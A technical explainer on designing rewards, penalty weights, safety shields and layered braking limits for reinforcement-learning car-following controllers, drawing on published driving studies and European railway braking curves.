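A rare condition that lasts for a whole trip has a different effect. Suppose the brakes deliver only 5 m/s² on 1% of trips, the car can't detect which trips these are, and the penalty is w points for every metre short of the gap that the actual brakes need. Between 30 and 41.3 metres, each extra metre loses p points on every trip and avoids a penalty of w points on one trip in a hundred. The best gap on every trip is therefore 30 metres if w is 50p, the same as without weak brakes, but 41.3 metres if w is 200p. Because a modest change in w near 100p can move the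 car by 11 metres, a hard limit is a safer way to allow for weak brakes.

### Rewards for a preferred gap

A designer can reward the controller most at a chosen gap and less on either side, instead of punishing short gaps. This gives the controller a target, which the designer can set above the minimum.

In *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning*, Hart, Okhrin and Treiber (2021) put the reward's peak at a gap of 2 metres plus the car's speed multiplied by a time gap T. They trained three controllers, with T set to 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds, and had each follow a recorded drive from Naples. Each kept approximately the time gap set in its reward. At 15 m/s, the rewards peak at gaps of 17, 24.5 and 32 metres, while the RSS formula with the running example's values requires 15.0 metres. Raising T from 1.0 to 2.0 seconds therefore increases the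 margin from 2 to 17 metres.

The same study tested a hard stop. The leader was driving below the follower's desired speed of 15 m/s when it braked at 9 m/s², and the follower stopped without a collision, braking at about 5 m/s². For open roads, Hart and colleagues used a step instead of a peak, so the reward rises with speed up to the desired speed and drops to zero above it. The car settled at the desired speed, as expected from the analysis of step penalties.

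Kumar and colleagues used a similar preferred gap of 2 metres plus 1.5 seconds of travel. They trained two controllers with different learning algorithms and tested them behind 63 recorded vehicles at an intersection in Athens. Both controllers stayed near the preferred gap and followed more closely than the human drivers had. In one recording, the lead vehicle slowed and then sped back up to about 10 m/s. The controllers returned to a gap of about 20 metres, while the human driver kept about 40.

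Kumar and colleagues say the shorter gaps improve efficiency without reducing safety, because times to collision were similar to those of the human drivers and no collisions occurred. But when two vehicles travel at the same speed, time to collision does not reflect how short the gap between them is. The software also overrides the learned policy with full braking whenever the gap falls below a calculated safe distance, so the reward alone does not explain why there were no collisions.

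The peak in this reward is also very flat. With g for the gap and g* for the preferred gap, their formula simplifies to

exp(−[ln(g ÷ g*)]² ÷ 2).

A car at half the preferred gap still receives 79% of the maximum reward, compared with 61% under Hart and colleagues' reward. Because the peak is flat, a small additional term can shift the target. At 25 m/s, the preferred gap is 39.5 metres and the distance reward has a weight of 1.5. Adding a bonus of 0.013 points per metre for closeness would reduce the best gap to 30 metres. A preferred gap is therefore a dependable margin only if no other term rewards driving closer, or if a hard limit is set below it.

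### Copying the most common human gap

Zhu and colleagues took their preferred headway from the recordings on Interstate 80. The reward at each headway is the height of the lognormal curve they fitted to the human data, so the most common headway earns the most. A second term is a logarithmic penalty on times to collision below 7 seconds, which grows without bound as a collision approaches. A third term penalizes jerk, and all three have a weight of 1.

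The trained controller drove more safely than the recorded drivers by the study's main measure. The time to collision fell below 5 seconds at some point in about 8% of its car-following events, compared with nearly 35% for the humans. Its headways stayed between 1 and 2 seconds, while human headways ranged from almost 0 to 6 seconds, so it avoided both the worst tailgating and the long, cautious gaps. These results come from a simulation in which the lead cars replayed their recorded movements and the controller had perfect measurements. The measure also favours the controller, because the controller's reward directly penalizes short times to collision.

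The fitted curve peaks at about 1.26 seconds, which is shorter than the median of 1.5 because the distribution has a long tail of larger headways. About two thirds of the recorded headways were longer than the headway with the highest reward. At 25 m/s, a headway of 1.26 seconds leaves a gap of 26.5 metres behind a five-metre car, 3.5 metres less than the minimum in the running example.

| Headway | Reward from the fitted curve |
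|---|---|
| 0.9 s (fines begin in Germany) | 0.49 |
| 1.26 s (most common) | 0.66 |
| 2.0 s (advice in several US driver training programmes) | 0.38 |

A car following at the headway where German fines begin scores higher on this term than one that keeps the recommended two seconds. The curve shows only how common each headway is, so a designer should base the preferred gap on the required stopping distance plus a margin, as with a tightened limit.

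### Weights that hide the trade-off

Most studies of reinforcement learning for driving use a weighted sum of reward terms, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025). *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds no intuitive guidelines for choosing those weights by hand. Designers usually try a set of weights, watch the result and adjust. All eight research groups that answered a survey by Knox, Allievi and colleagues described designing their driving rewards by this kind of trial and error. The resulting paper, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), warns that the final weights may suit only the learning algorithm, training time and situations used in testing.

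Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, explain why tuning penalty weights is laborious. A weight sets the rate at which a system trades performance against a requirement, but not how fully the system ends up meeting that requirement. In their example, a designer wants to remove half of a neural network's connections. Finding a weight that comes within one percentage point of this target takes seven complete training runs, whereas a method that enforces the target directly needs one.

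Ramirez and colleagues criticize sums that penalize the limited quantity at every value, not only beyond the threshold. For some problems, no weight makes such a sum work. In the car example, the sum subtracts w points for every metre closer, even at 80 metres, so each metre closer is worth p − w points. The car closes in completely if w is below p and drops back as far as possible if w is above p, and no value of w makes 30 metres the single best gap. Their criticism doesn't extend to penalties that apply only to violations, such as the linear one that starts at 30 metres.

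They also object that including a safety requirement as a term in a sum makes it easy to weaken unnoticed. Someone has to defend a visible change such as cutting a minimum gap from 30 to 25 metres, but reducing a penalty weight from 100 to 10 looks like routine tuning. In the noisy example, that reduction raises the share of time below the limit from 1% to 10%. An approver can make such a change visible by asking for both the weights and p ÷ w, the rate of shortfalls they imply.

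Comparing weights alone can mislead because the terms have different units. The reward in *Risk-anticipatory autonomous driving strategies considering vehicles' weights* (2024) includes a speed bonus that is rescaled to a standard range and a linear penalty, which is not rescaled, for each metre per second above the speed limit. If speeds span 30 m/s, a weight of 1 on the rescaled bonus is worth a thirtieth of a point per metre per second, so a penalty weight well below 1 could hold the car at the limit. The designer has to convert both terms to points per metre per second before comparing them.

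To set the slope of a linear penalty, a designer can estimate p by training with hard limits of 30 and 31 metres and comparing the rewards, then divide p by the acceptable rate of shortfalls. The designer needs to repeat this whenever the reward changes, for example when someone adds a bonus for punctuality. Some newer designs reduce that work. CaRL, which the 2025 survey describes, mainly rewards completing the route, and an infraction either ends the episode or multiplies the reward by a penalty factor. Because the factor removes a fixed share of the reward, doubling the points for the route also doubles the points lost to an infraction.

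Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, so that the terms need no separate weights. Governments already price small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. It is harder to price the other effects of driving, such as a passenger's fear when the car brakes late.

### Rewards that favour a crash over waiting

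The most serious errors that Knox and colleagues found concern the penalty for a collision. They calculated the total reward for two trips under nine published reward functions for driving. In one trip, the car stays parked. In the other, it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine functions gave the trip with the crash a higher total.

They then calculated how many crashes each reward tolerates before staying parked becomes the better choice. Suppose a completed trip earns 100 points, a trip that ends in a crash loses C points and staying parked earns nothing. Driving is worthwhile as long as the share of trips that end in a crash is below

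100 ÷ (100 + C).

With a crash penalty of C = 50, the reward favours driving even if nearly two thirds of trips end in a crash. Allowing only one crash in 100,000 trips requires a penalty of about 10 million points. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would favour driving at 2,000 times the researchers' rough estimate of the crash rate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

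One reason to set a low collision penalty is that a policy crashes often early in training. With a realistic penalty, it would get the most reward by staying parked and would never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues propose starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves, or starting from a policy that can already drive.

Methods that adjust the penalty weight automatically can also make the controller too cautious. Peng and colleagues describe a multiplier that rises each round by the amount that the probability of a safe run falls short of the target. If the target is 99.9% and an early policy is safe in 70% of runs, the multiplier rises by 0.299 in one round. A perfectly safe policy later lowers it by 0.001 per round, so undoing that increase takes about 300 rounds. Their method slows or stops the increases while the shortfall is large.

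Knox and colleagues object more generally to rewarding behaviour, such as staying away from other cars, instead of outcomes, such as arriving without a collision. A controller trained this way may keep up the behaviour even when it makes the outcome worse. Their objection also applies to a reward for keeping a 40-metre gap. But emergency stops are so rare that a simulation of ordinary traffic may contain none, and a controller that learns only from collisions would then not learn to prepare for them. A designer can add emergency stops to the training, or keep the reward for the preferred gap and report collisions separately.

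*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) shows both the benefit and the risk of rewarding distance. It notes that a controller may drive a car into an obstacle rather than wait behind it if the accumulated penalty for waiting exceeds the penalty for a collision. The paper adds a penalty that increases as the car gets closer and is highest at contact. When one car follows directly behind another, this penalty falls to one sixteenth of its maximum at the RSS distance, which still gives the controller some incentive to stay further back than RSS requires. The paper tests this penalty in simulated intersections without traffic lights.

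| Outcome | Lightest traffic, without closeness penalty | Lightest traffic, with it | Heaviest traffic, without it | Heaviest traffic, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 64.0% | 73.1% | 36.3% | 48.4% |
| Collision | 35.5% | 19.6% | 62.7% | 38.8% |
| Left the road | 0.2% | 7.3% | 0.0% | 12.8% |

The penalty prevented many collisions, but the number of cars leaving the road rose by about half as much as collisions fell. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and completing the trip. Cars probably left the road more often because steering away from other vehicles reduces the closeness penalty even when it takes the car towards the edge of the road. The reward already included a penalty for leaving the road, as large as the one for a collision at top speed, but it did not prevent the increase. A designer who adds a penalty for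 one hazard should therefore measure every other kind of failure before and after.

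## Using a shield without letting the controller rely on it

Penalties and tightened limits influence what a controller learns, but it can still choose a dangerous action in a situation it never met in training. A shield can block that action because it checks every proposed action while the machine is running. But a shield doesn't restore a safety margin, and if it is removed, a controller trained behind it can be more dangerous than one that never had a shield.

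### How a shield decides

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought shields from software verification into reinforcement learning. Their shield repeats four steps.

1. Receive the action that the policy proposes.

2. Predict every state the action could lead to, including the worst behaviour of the surroundings.

3. Check that a safe continuation exists from each of those states, meaning that the machine can stay within its limits from then on, whatever happens.

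4. Pass the action on if the check succeeds, and substitute a safe one if it fails.

The third step makes the shield act early. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate it with a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow. Up to two litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and the valve has to stay open for at least three seconds. Opening it can add six litres before it can be closed, so the shield blocks opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

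Shields handle unsafe actions in different ways. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts the methods into masking, replacement and projection. Suppose the policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s², but the shield can verify only actions between full braking at 6 m/s² and accelerating at 0.5 m/s².

| Method | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Masking | The policy can choose only from the verified range |
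| Replacement by a fail-safe action | Brakes, for instance at 6 m/s² |
| Replacement by a random safe action | Does anything in the verified range, with equal probability |
| Projection | Accelerates at 0.5 m/s², the safe action closest to the proposal |

Projection interferes least with the policy, but it turns every unsafe proposal into an action on the edge of the safe range. A policy that often proposes unsafe actions will therefore spend much of its training at that edge.

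Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on a simulated drone that had to hover at a fixed point, using five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each. None of the shielded drones broke a limit, even during training. Random replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened much less often than projection. The intervention figure for masking measures the size of the permitted range, so it isn't directly comparable. The drone's reward is highest at the hovering point and falls with distance from it, so the drone earns no extra reward by approaching its limits. The ranking may be different for a car whose reward rises as it gets closer to its limit.

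### Why the margin doesn't come back

When a shield replaces an action, the designer has to decide what reward the policy receives for its original proposal. Alshiekh and colleagues describe one option, which is to give it the normal reward for the shield's action. They note that the policy then "never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions". In the car example, a policy that keeps trying to accelerate at the 30-metre limit earns as much as one that holds its speed there, as long as the shield's corrections are small. Both earn more than a policy that stays at 40 metres.

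Control barrier functions, a common basis for projection shields, show how the slack disappears. They limit how fast the slack h may shrink to a fixed fraction γ of what is left:

rate of change of h ≥ −γh.

A controller that always pushes as hard as this allows has a slack of

h(t) = h(0) × e^(−γt)

after t seconds. With a rate of 0.5 per second, 20 metres of slack falls to 7.4 metres after two seconds, 2.7 after four and 1.0 after six. A rate of 0.1 stretches the six seconds to 30. The slack never quite reaches zero, so the controller never breaks the limit, but no choice of rate leaves a lasting margin.

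The same condition determines how hard the car may accelerate. At 25 m/s, each extra 1 m/s of the follower's speed adds about 4.8 metres to the RSS minimum. If the leader holds its speed, a rate of 0.5 allows an acceleration of about 2 m/s² with 20 metres of slack, 0.5 m/s² with 5 metres and 0.1 m/s² with 1 metre. The car therefore approaches the limit smoothly, which makes the approach easy to miss in a log of accelerations.

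A more pessimistic shield moves the resting point without removing the problem. Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, built a projection shield for motorway driving that assumes at every step that the leader is braking as hard as it can. With v for the follower's speed, x for its acceleration and b for its hardest braking, the condition becomes

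v(1 + x ÷ b) ≤ γh.

At a steady speed x is zero, so the slack must be at least v ÷ γ. With Wang's rate of 3 per second, that is 8.3 metres at 25 m/s. Wang also assumes equal brakes and no reaction time, so the minimum gap at equal speeds is zero and the shield would allow a total gap of 8.3 metres. A controller rewarded for closeness would settle at that gap, which is more than 20 metres less than the minimum gap in the running example. An approver therefore needs to calculate the steady gap that a shield permits, because the shield's documentation may give only the formula and the rate.

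### Hard braking at the edge

A car with no slack has to brake as if in an emergency even in ordinary traffic. Suppose the leader brakes at 2.8 m/s², which is hard but ordinary in the Michigan data. As the leader slows, its stopping distance shrinks and the RSS minimum grows, which uses up about 4.6 metres of slack during the follower's half-second reaction time. A car that began with 5 metres of slack is still within the limit and can match the leader's braking, after which its slack grows again. A car that began with none violates the limit at once, and its shield brakes at 6 m/s².

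The hard braking opens the gap, the policy closes it again, and the cycle repeats the next time the leader touches the brakes. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes policies that keep triggering overrides in this way and calls the resulting oscillation "chattering". Passengers feel it, and drivers behind have to brake too.

*Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2020) reports counts of hard braking under two shields, each tested in 15,000 simulated motorway drives in deliberately aggressive traffic. The first shield braked fully whenever the gap fell below the RSS distance. The second also simulated what the driving policy would do next, and intervened only if another action was clearly safer.

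| Result per 1,000 km | RSS shield | Shield that predicts the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking (over 2.3 m/s²) | 92.6 | 58.3 |
| Collisions | 8.5 | 7.5 |

The RSS shield braked hard about once every 11 kilometres. The second shield braked hard 37% less often and raised the average speed from 56 to 59 km/h. The difference in total collisions (61 against 54) is small enough to be due to chance.

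Cao and colleagues allowed the second car's shield to act only inside the RSS distance, so whenever it withheld an intervention, it left the car closer than RSS permits. Fewer interventions therefore don't mean that the car kept a longer gap. A low intervention rate can come from a cautious controller or from a shield that tolerates short gaps, and an approver needs the distribution of slack to tell them apart.

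### When the shield's model is wrong

A shield's guarantee covers only what its model predicts. Krasowski and colleagues require a model that includes every safety-relevant behaviour of the real system, with bounds on disturbances, and say that provably safe methods can't be used without one. If the shield's model uses a braking deceleration of 6 m/s² but wet brakes deliver only 5, the shield allows the 30-metre gap from which the car in the earlier test hit the car ahead at 10.6 m/s.

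Pessimistic assumptions can make a shield too restrictive. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff predict every position that surrounding vehicles could reach. They warn that the car has little room to drive if the bounds are too wide, but that narrowing them too much misses real behaviour. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, adds that a loosely written safety specification may leave only trivially safe actions, such as standing still at a junction.

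Other drivers can also leave the shield with no acceptable action. After an illegal cut-in, Wang's shield may be unable to restore the gap in front within one time step while also keeping its full distance from the car behind. It then requires only that the car avoid a collision with the one behind, and it allows more time to restore the gap in front. An approver should ask for a list of such exceptions, because the guarantee is weaker whenever one applies.

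Some of these failures are avoidable if the shield doesn't share its inputs with the controller. If both use a radar that overestimates distance by 1.5 metres, both will act on the same wrong distance. A separate distance sensor, and braking values from tests of worn vehicles, could help the shield catch errors that the controller can't detect.

### What the controller learns behind a shield

Switching the shield off in simulation is the clearest way to measure how far a controller relies on it. Wang did this with policies trained on recordings of German motorways. The car had to reach a goal area within 40 seconds. One policy had trained without a shield, one with a shield whose corrections carried no penalty, and one with a shield whose corrections reduced the reward.

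| Training | Reached the goal, shield on | Reached the goal, shield off | Collisions, shield off | Left the road, shield off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | Not tested | 83.4% | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| Shield, free corrections | 93.2% | 47.7% | 29.3% | 18.9% |
| Shield, charged corrections | 88.1% | 90.0% | 4.3% | 0.3% |

With the shield on, neither shielded policy had an accident. With it off, the policy trained with no penalty for corrections crashed almost ten times as often as the policy trained without a shield. The lane-changing study by Krasowski and colleagues found the same pattern with masking. Two policies trained with the shield collided in 23% and 27% of tests when it was removed, compared with about 1% for policies trained without one. The researchers explain that the shielded policies had never experienced dangerous situations and their penalties, so they had not learned to handle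 them.

Testing the policy without the shield is useful even if the shield will always be on in service, because a shield that allows a bad action when its model is wrong gives no more protection at that moment than one that is switched off. Removing the shield completely is a harsher test than most real faults, since a faulty shield usually still blocks some bad actions. The collision rates therefore indicate how much the policy depends on the shield, not how often the car would crash in service.

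### Charging for interventions

Wang's penalty was proportional to the size of each correction. The policy lost 50 points for a correction as large as the car's maximum acceleration and 1,000 for a collision. As the table shows, this removed most of the reliance on the shield but lowered the share of goals reached by five percentage points. In a second simulator, where other vehicles reacted to the car, the policy trained with the penalty did better even with the shield on, reaching the goal in 82% of tests, compared with 69% for the policy trained without it. In the drone experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, a penalty for each intervention gave the highest reward and the lowest intervention rate for both replacement and projection.

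Penalizing the controller for the shield's corrections doesn't always help. In a small grid world, Alshiekh and colleagues found that the shielded robot learned the best path only when corrections carried no penalty and it could propose three actions in order of preference. With penalties, it settled for a longer route because they had discouraged it from trying moves close to the forbidden ones.

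Penalizing interventions also doesn't create a margin by itself. The controller can most easily avoid the penalty by proposing exactly the action that the shield would have allowed. The car then stays at 30 metres with no margin, and the intervention log shows no problem because the shield never has to intervene.

Sensor errors change this result, as they do for the step penalty in the previous section. Suppose the shield has its own distance sensor, whose readings differ from the controller's by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The shield intervenes whenever its reading is below 30 metres. If each metre closer earns 1 point per reading, the controller's best margin above 30 metres depends on the penalty for each intervention.

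| Charge per intervention | Best margin | Readings with an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | None | Nearly all |
| 10 points | 1.02 m | 2.1% |
| 100 points | 1.48 m | 0.15% |
| 1,000 points | 1.83 m | 0.01% |

A 1-point penalty for using the shield is less than the controller gains by pushing against the limit, so it relies on the shield permanently. Above about 10 points, each tenfold increase in the penalty adds less than half a metre to the margin the controller keeps from the limit. That margin covers disagreement between the sensors, but it is far too small for weak brakes, which need 11.3 metres.

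### Training with the shield or without it

Several recent papers recommend training and operating a controller with the same shield. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) found that this eliminated violations during training, improved final performance and reduced chattering. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots trained this way learned to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. An override can interrupt a manoeuvre, so it may reduce the policy's reward even without an explicit penalty.

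*FAITH* (2026) relies on that effect alone. Its reward contains no safety term, and the policy adapts to interventions only through their consequences for the task. This avoids a conflict between safety and performance in a single objective. But when a car drives at the limit, a gentle correction barely affects the task, so the policy has little to adapt to.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a policy trained behind a shield can still become the best one that respects the constraint, which answers the common worry that shields limit the performance a policy can eventually reach. But where the objective rewards closeness, the best policy that respects a 30-metre limit stays at 30 metres.

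The evidence on adding a shield only after training is mixed. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) tested cruise control and several other tasks, and found that policies trained with the shield outperformed those given it afterwards. It attributes the difference to policies learning an unsafe strategy that the shield then kept interrupting. In the lane-changing study, policies trained without a shield and tested with one reached the goal in 87% of cases, the same as the better of the two policies trained with it. The policies trained without a shield had been penalized for collisions and short gaps, and collided in only about 1% of tests on their own, so the shield probably had less to correct. Without it, they had reached the goal in 95% and 97% of cases, so adding the shield still reduced their performance somewhat.

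For a car trained in simulation, where crashes harm nobody, this favours letting the policy encounter dangerous situations first, then continuing its training with the shield on and a penalty for corrections. None of these studies tested that sequence. On a real machine, the shield has to be on from the start, so penalising corrections and testing the controller in simulation with the shield off become more important.

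### A buffer before the limit

A designer can also require the controller to turn the system back before the shield has to intervene. In *POLICEd RL*, Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024) define a buffer zone just inside the limit and train the controller so that its actions there never move the system closer to the limit. They force the controller's neural network to behave as a linear formula inside the buffer, so they can verify the whole zone by checking its corners, with an allowance for how far the machine's own behaviour departs from linear. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum and a robot arm with seven joints.

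The guarantee assumes that the machine behaves the same way every time and that the model matches it. The limited quantity must also respond directly to the controller's action. Acceleration changes a car's speed first and its gap to the car ahead only later, so the gap itself doesn't meet this requirement, but the amount by which it exceeds the RSS minimum does, because that minimum depends on speed.

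If the buffer covers the last 5 metres of slack, the controller can get no closer than 35 metres, and an optimizing controller will settle at that distance. The benefit is that a disturbance can push the car into the buffer without breaking the rule. The buffer's width therefore has to be calculated in the same way as a tightened limit.

### Layers in train protection

European railways combine a buffer with a response that becomes firmer in stages. The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) explains that the onboard computer works backwards from where the train must stop. It first calculates the curve the train would follow under emergency braking, using the deceleration the brakes can be relied on to deliver. In the agency's example of a high-speed train, that is 70% to 74% of their nominal performance, after allowances for variation between brakes and for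 wet rails. The computer then derives a series of earlier limits from this curve.

| Limit | What happens there | Distance to the stopping point at 300 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Indication | The display tells the driver to prepare to brake | 7,513 m |
| Permitted speed | The driver should already be braking | 6,763 m |
| Warning | An alarm sounds | Between the limits above and below |
| Emergency brake intervention | The computer applies the emergency brake | 6,430 m |

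The driver has nine seconds between the indication and the permitted speed, and four more before the intervention. Some trains have another limit shortly before the intervention, at which the computer applies the ordinary service brake. The agency's reason is that frequent emergency braking can damage the train and track.

This layering solves the problem of harsh corrections. A small lapse triggers a message or an alarm, and only a large one triggers emergency braking. The layering also separates two kinds of margin. The allowance for weak brakes is built into the emergency braking curve, where neither the driver nor an automatic controller can use it up. The seconds before the intervention allow for human reactions and prevent needless emergency stops.

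The layers still depend on the model of the brakes. The agency calculates the distances for one passenger train at 160 km/h both from its measured deceleration and from a standard rating of its braking power. The sequence begins 2,107 metres before the stopping point with the first method and 2,464 metres before it with the second.

The layers also don't determine how close to the limit an operator drives. According to the agency, the display is meant to keep drivers as close as possible to the permitted speed, and the four or five seconds that Dutch drivers leave before it are their own habit. Emery (2017) writes in *Towards Automatic Train Operation for long distance services* that the automatic system in driverless metros follows a target speed curve that always stays below the intervention curve. Emery adds that automatic systems normally follow a driving strategy, such as keeping to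 the timetable or saving energy, instead of driving as fast as possible. The distance between the two curves is therefore a design choice, and a strategy that rewards speed would shrink it.

The same layers can apply to the car at 25 m/s, with the controller's own limit set at the 42.5 metres calculated for weak brakes and sensor error.

| Gap | Response | Railway counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 42.5 m | Hard limit inside the controller | Permitted speed |
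| 35 m | Separate software brakes at up to 3 m/s², and training charges the controller for it | Warning and service brake |
| 30 m | The shield brakes at 6 m/s² | Emergency brake |

The 5 metres between the last two rows are enough for the ordinary hard braking in the earlier calculation, which uses 4.6 metres. At other speeds, the designer should keep the slack in each row and recalculate the gap.

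An optimizing controller keeps closing the gap until it reaches the first of these limits that is a hard constraint or carries a penalty larger than the reward for a shorter gap. If its designers give it only the shield's limit, it will follow at 30 metres, and the alarms at the two outer limits will go off all day. If crossing 35 metres triggers a mild correction without a penalty, the controller will use that correction as part of normal driving. Designers therefore have to put the outermost limit in the controller's own optimization, and they should count time spent inside it as a fault even when the shield never acts.
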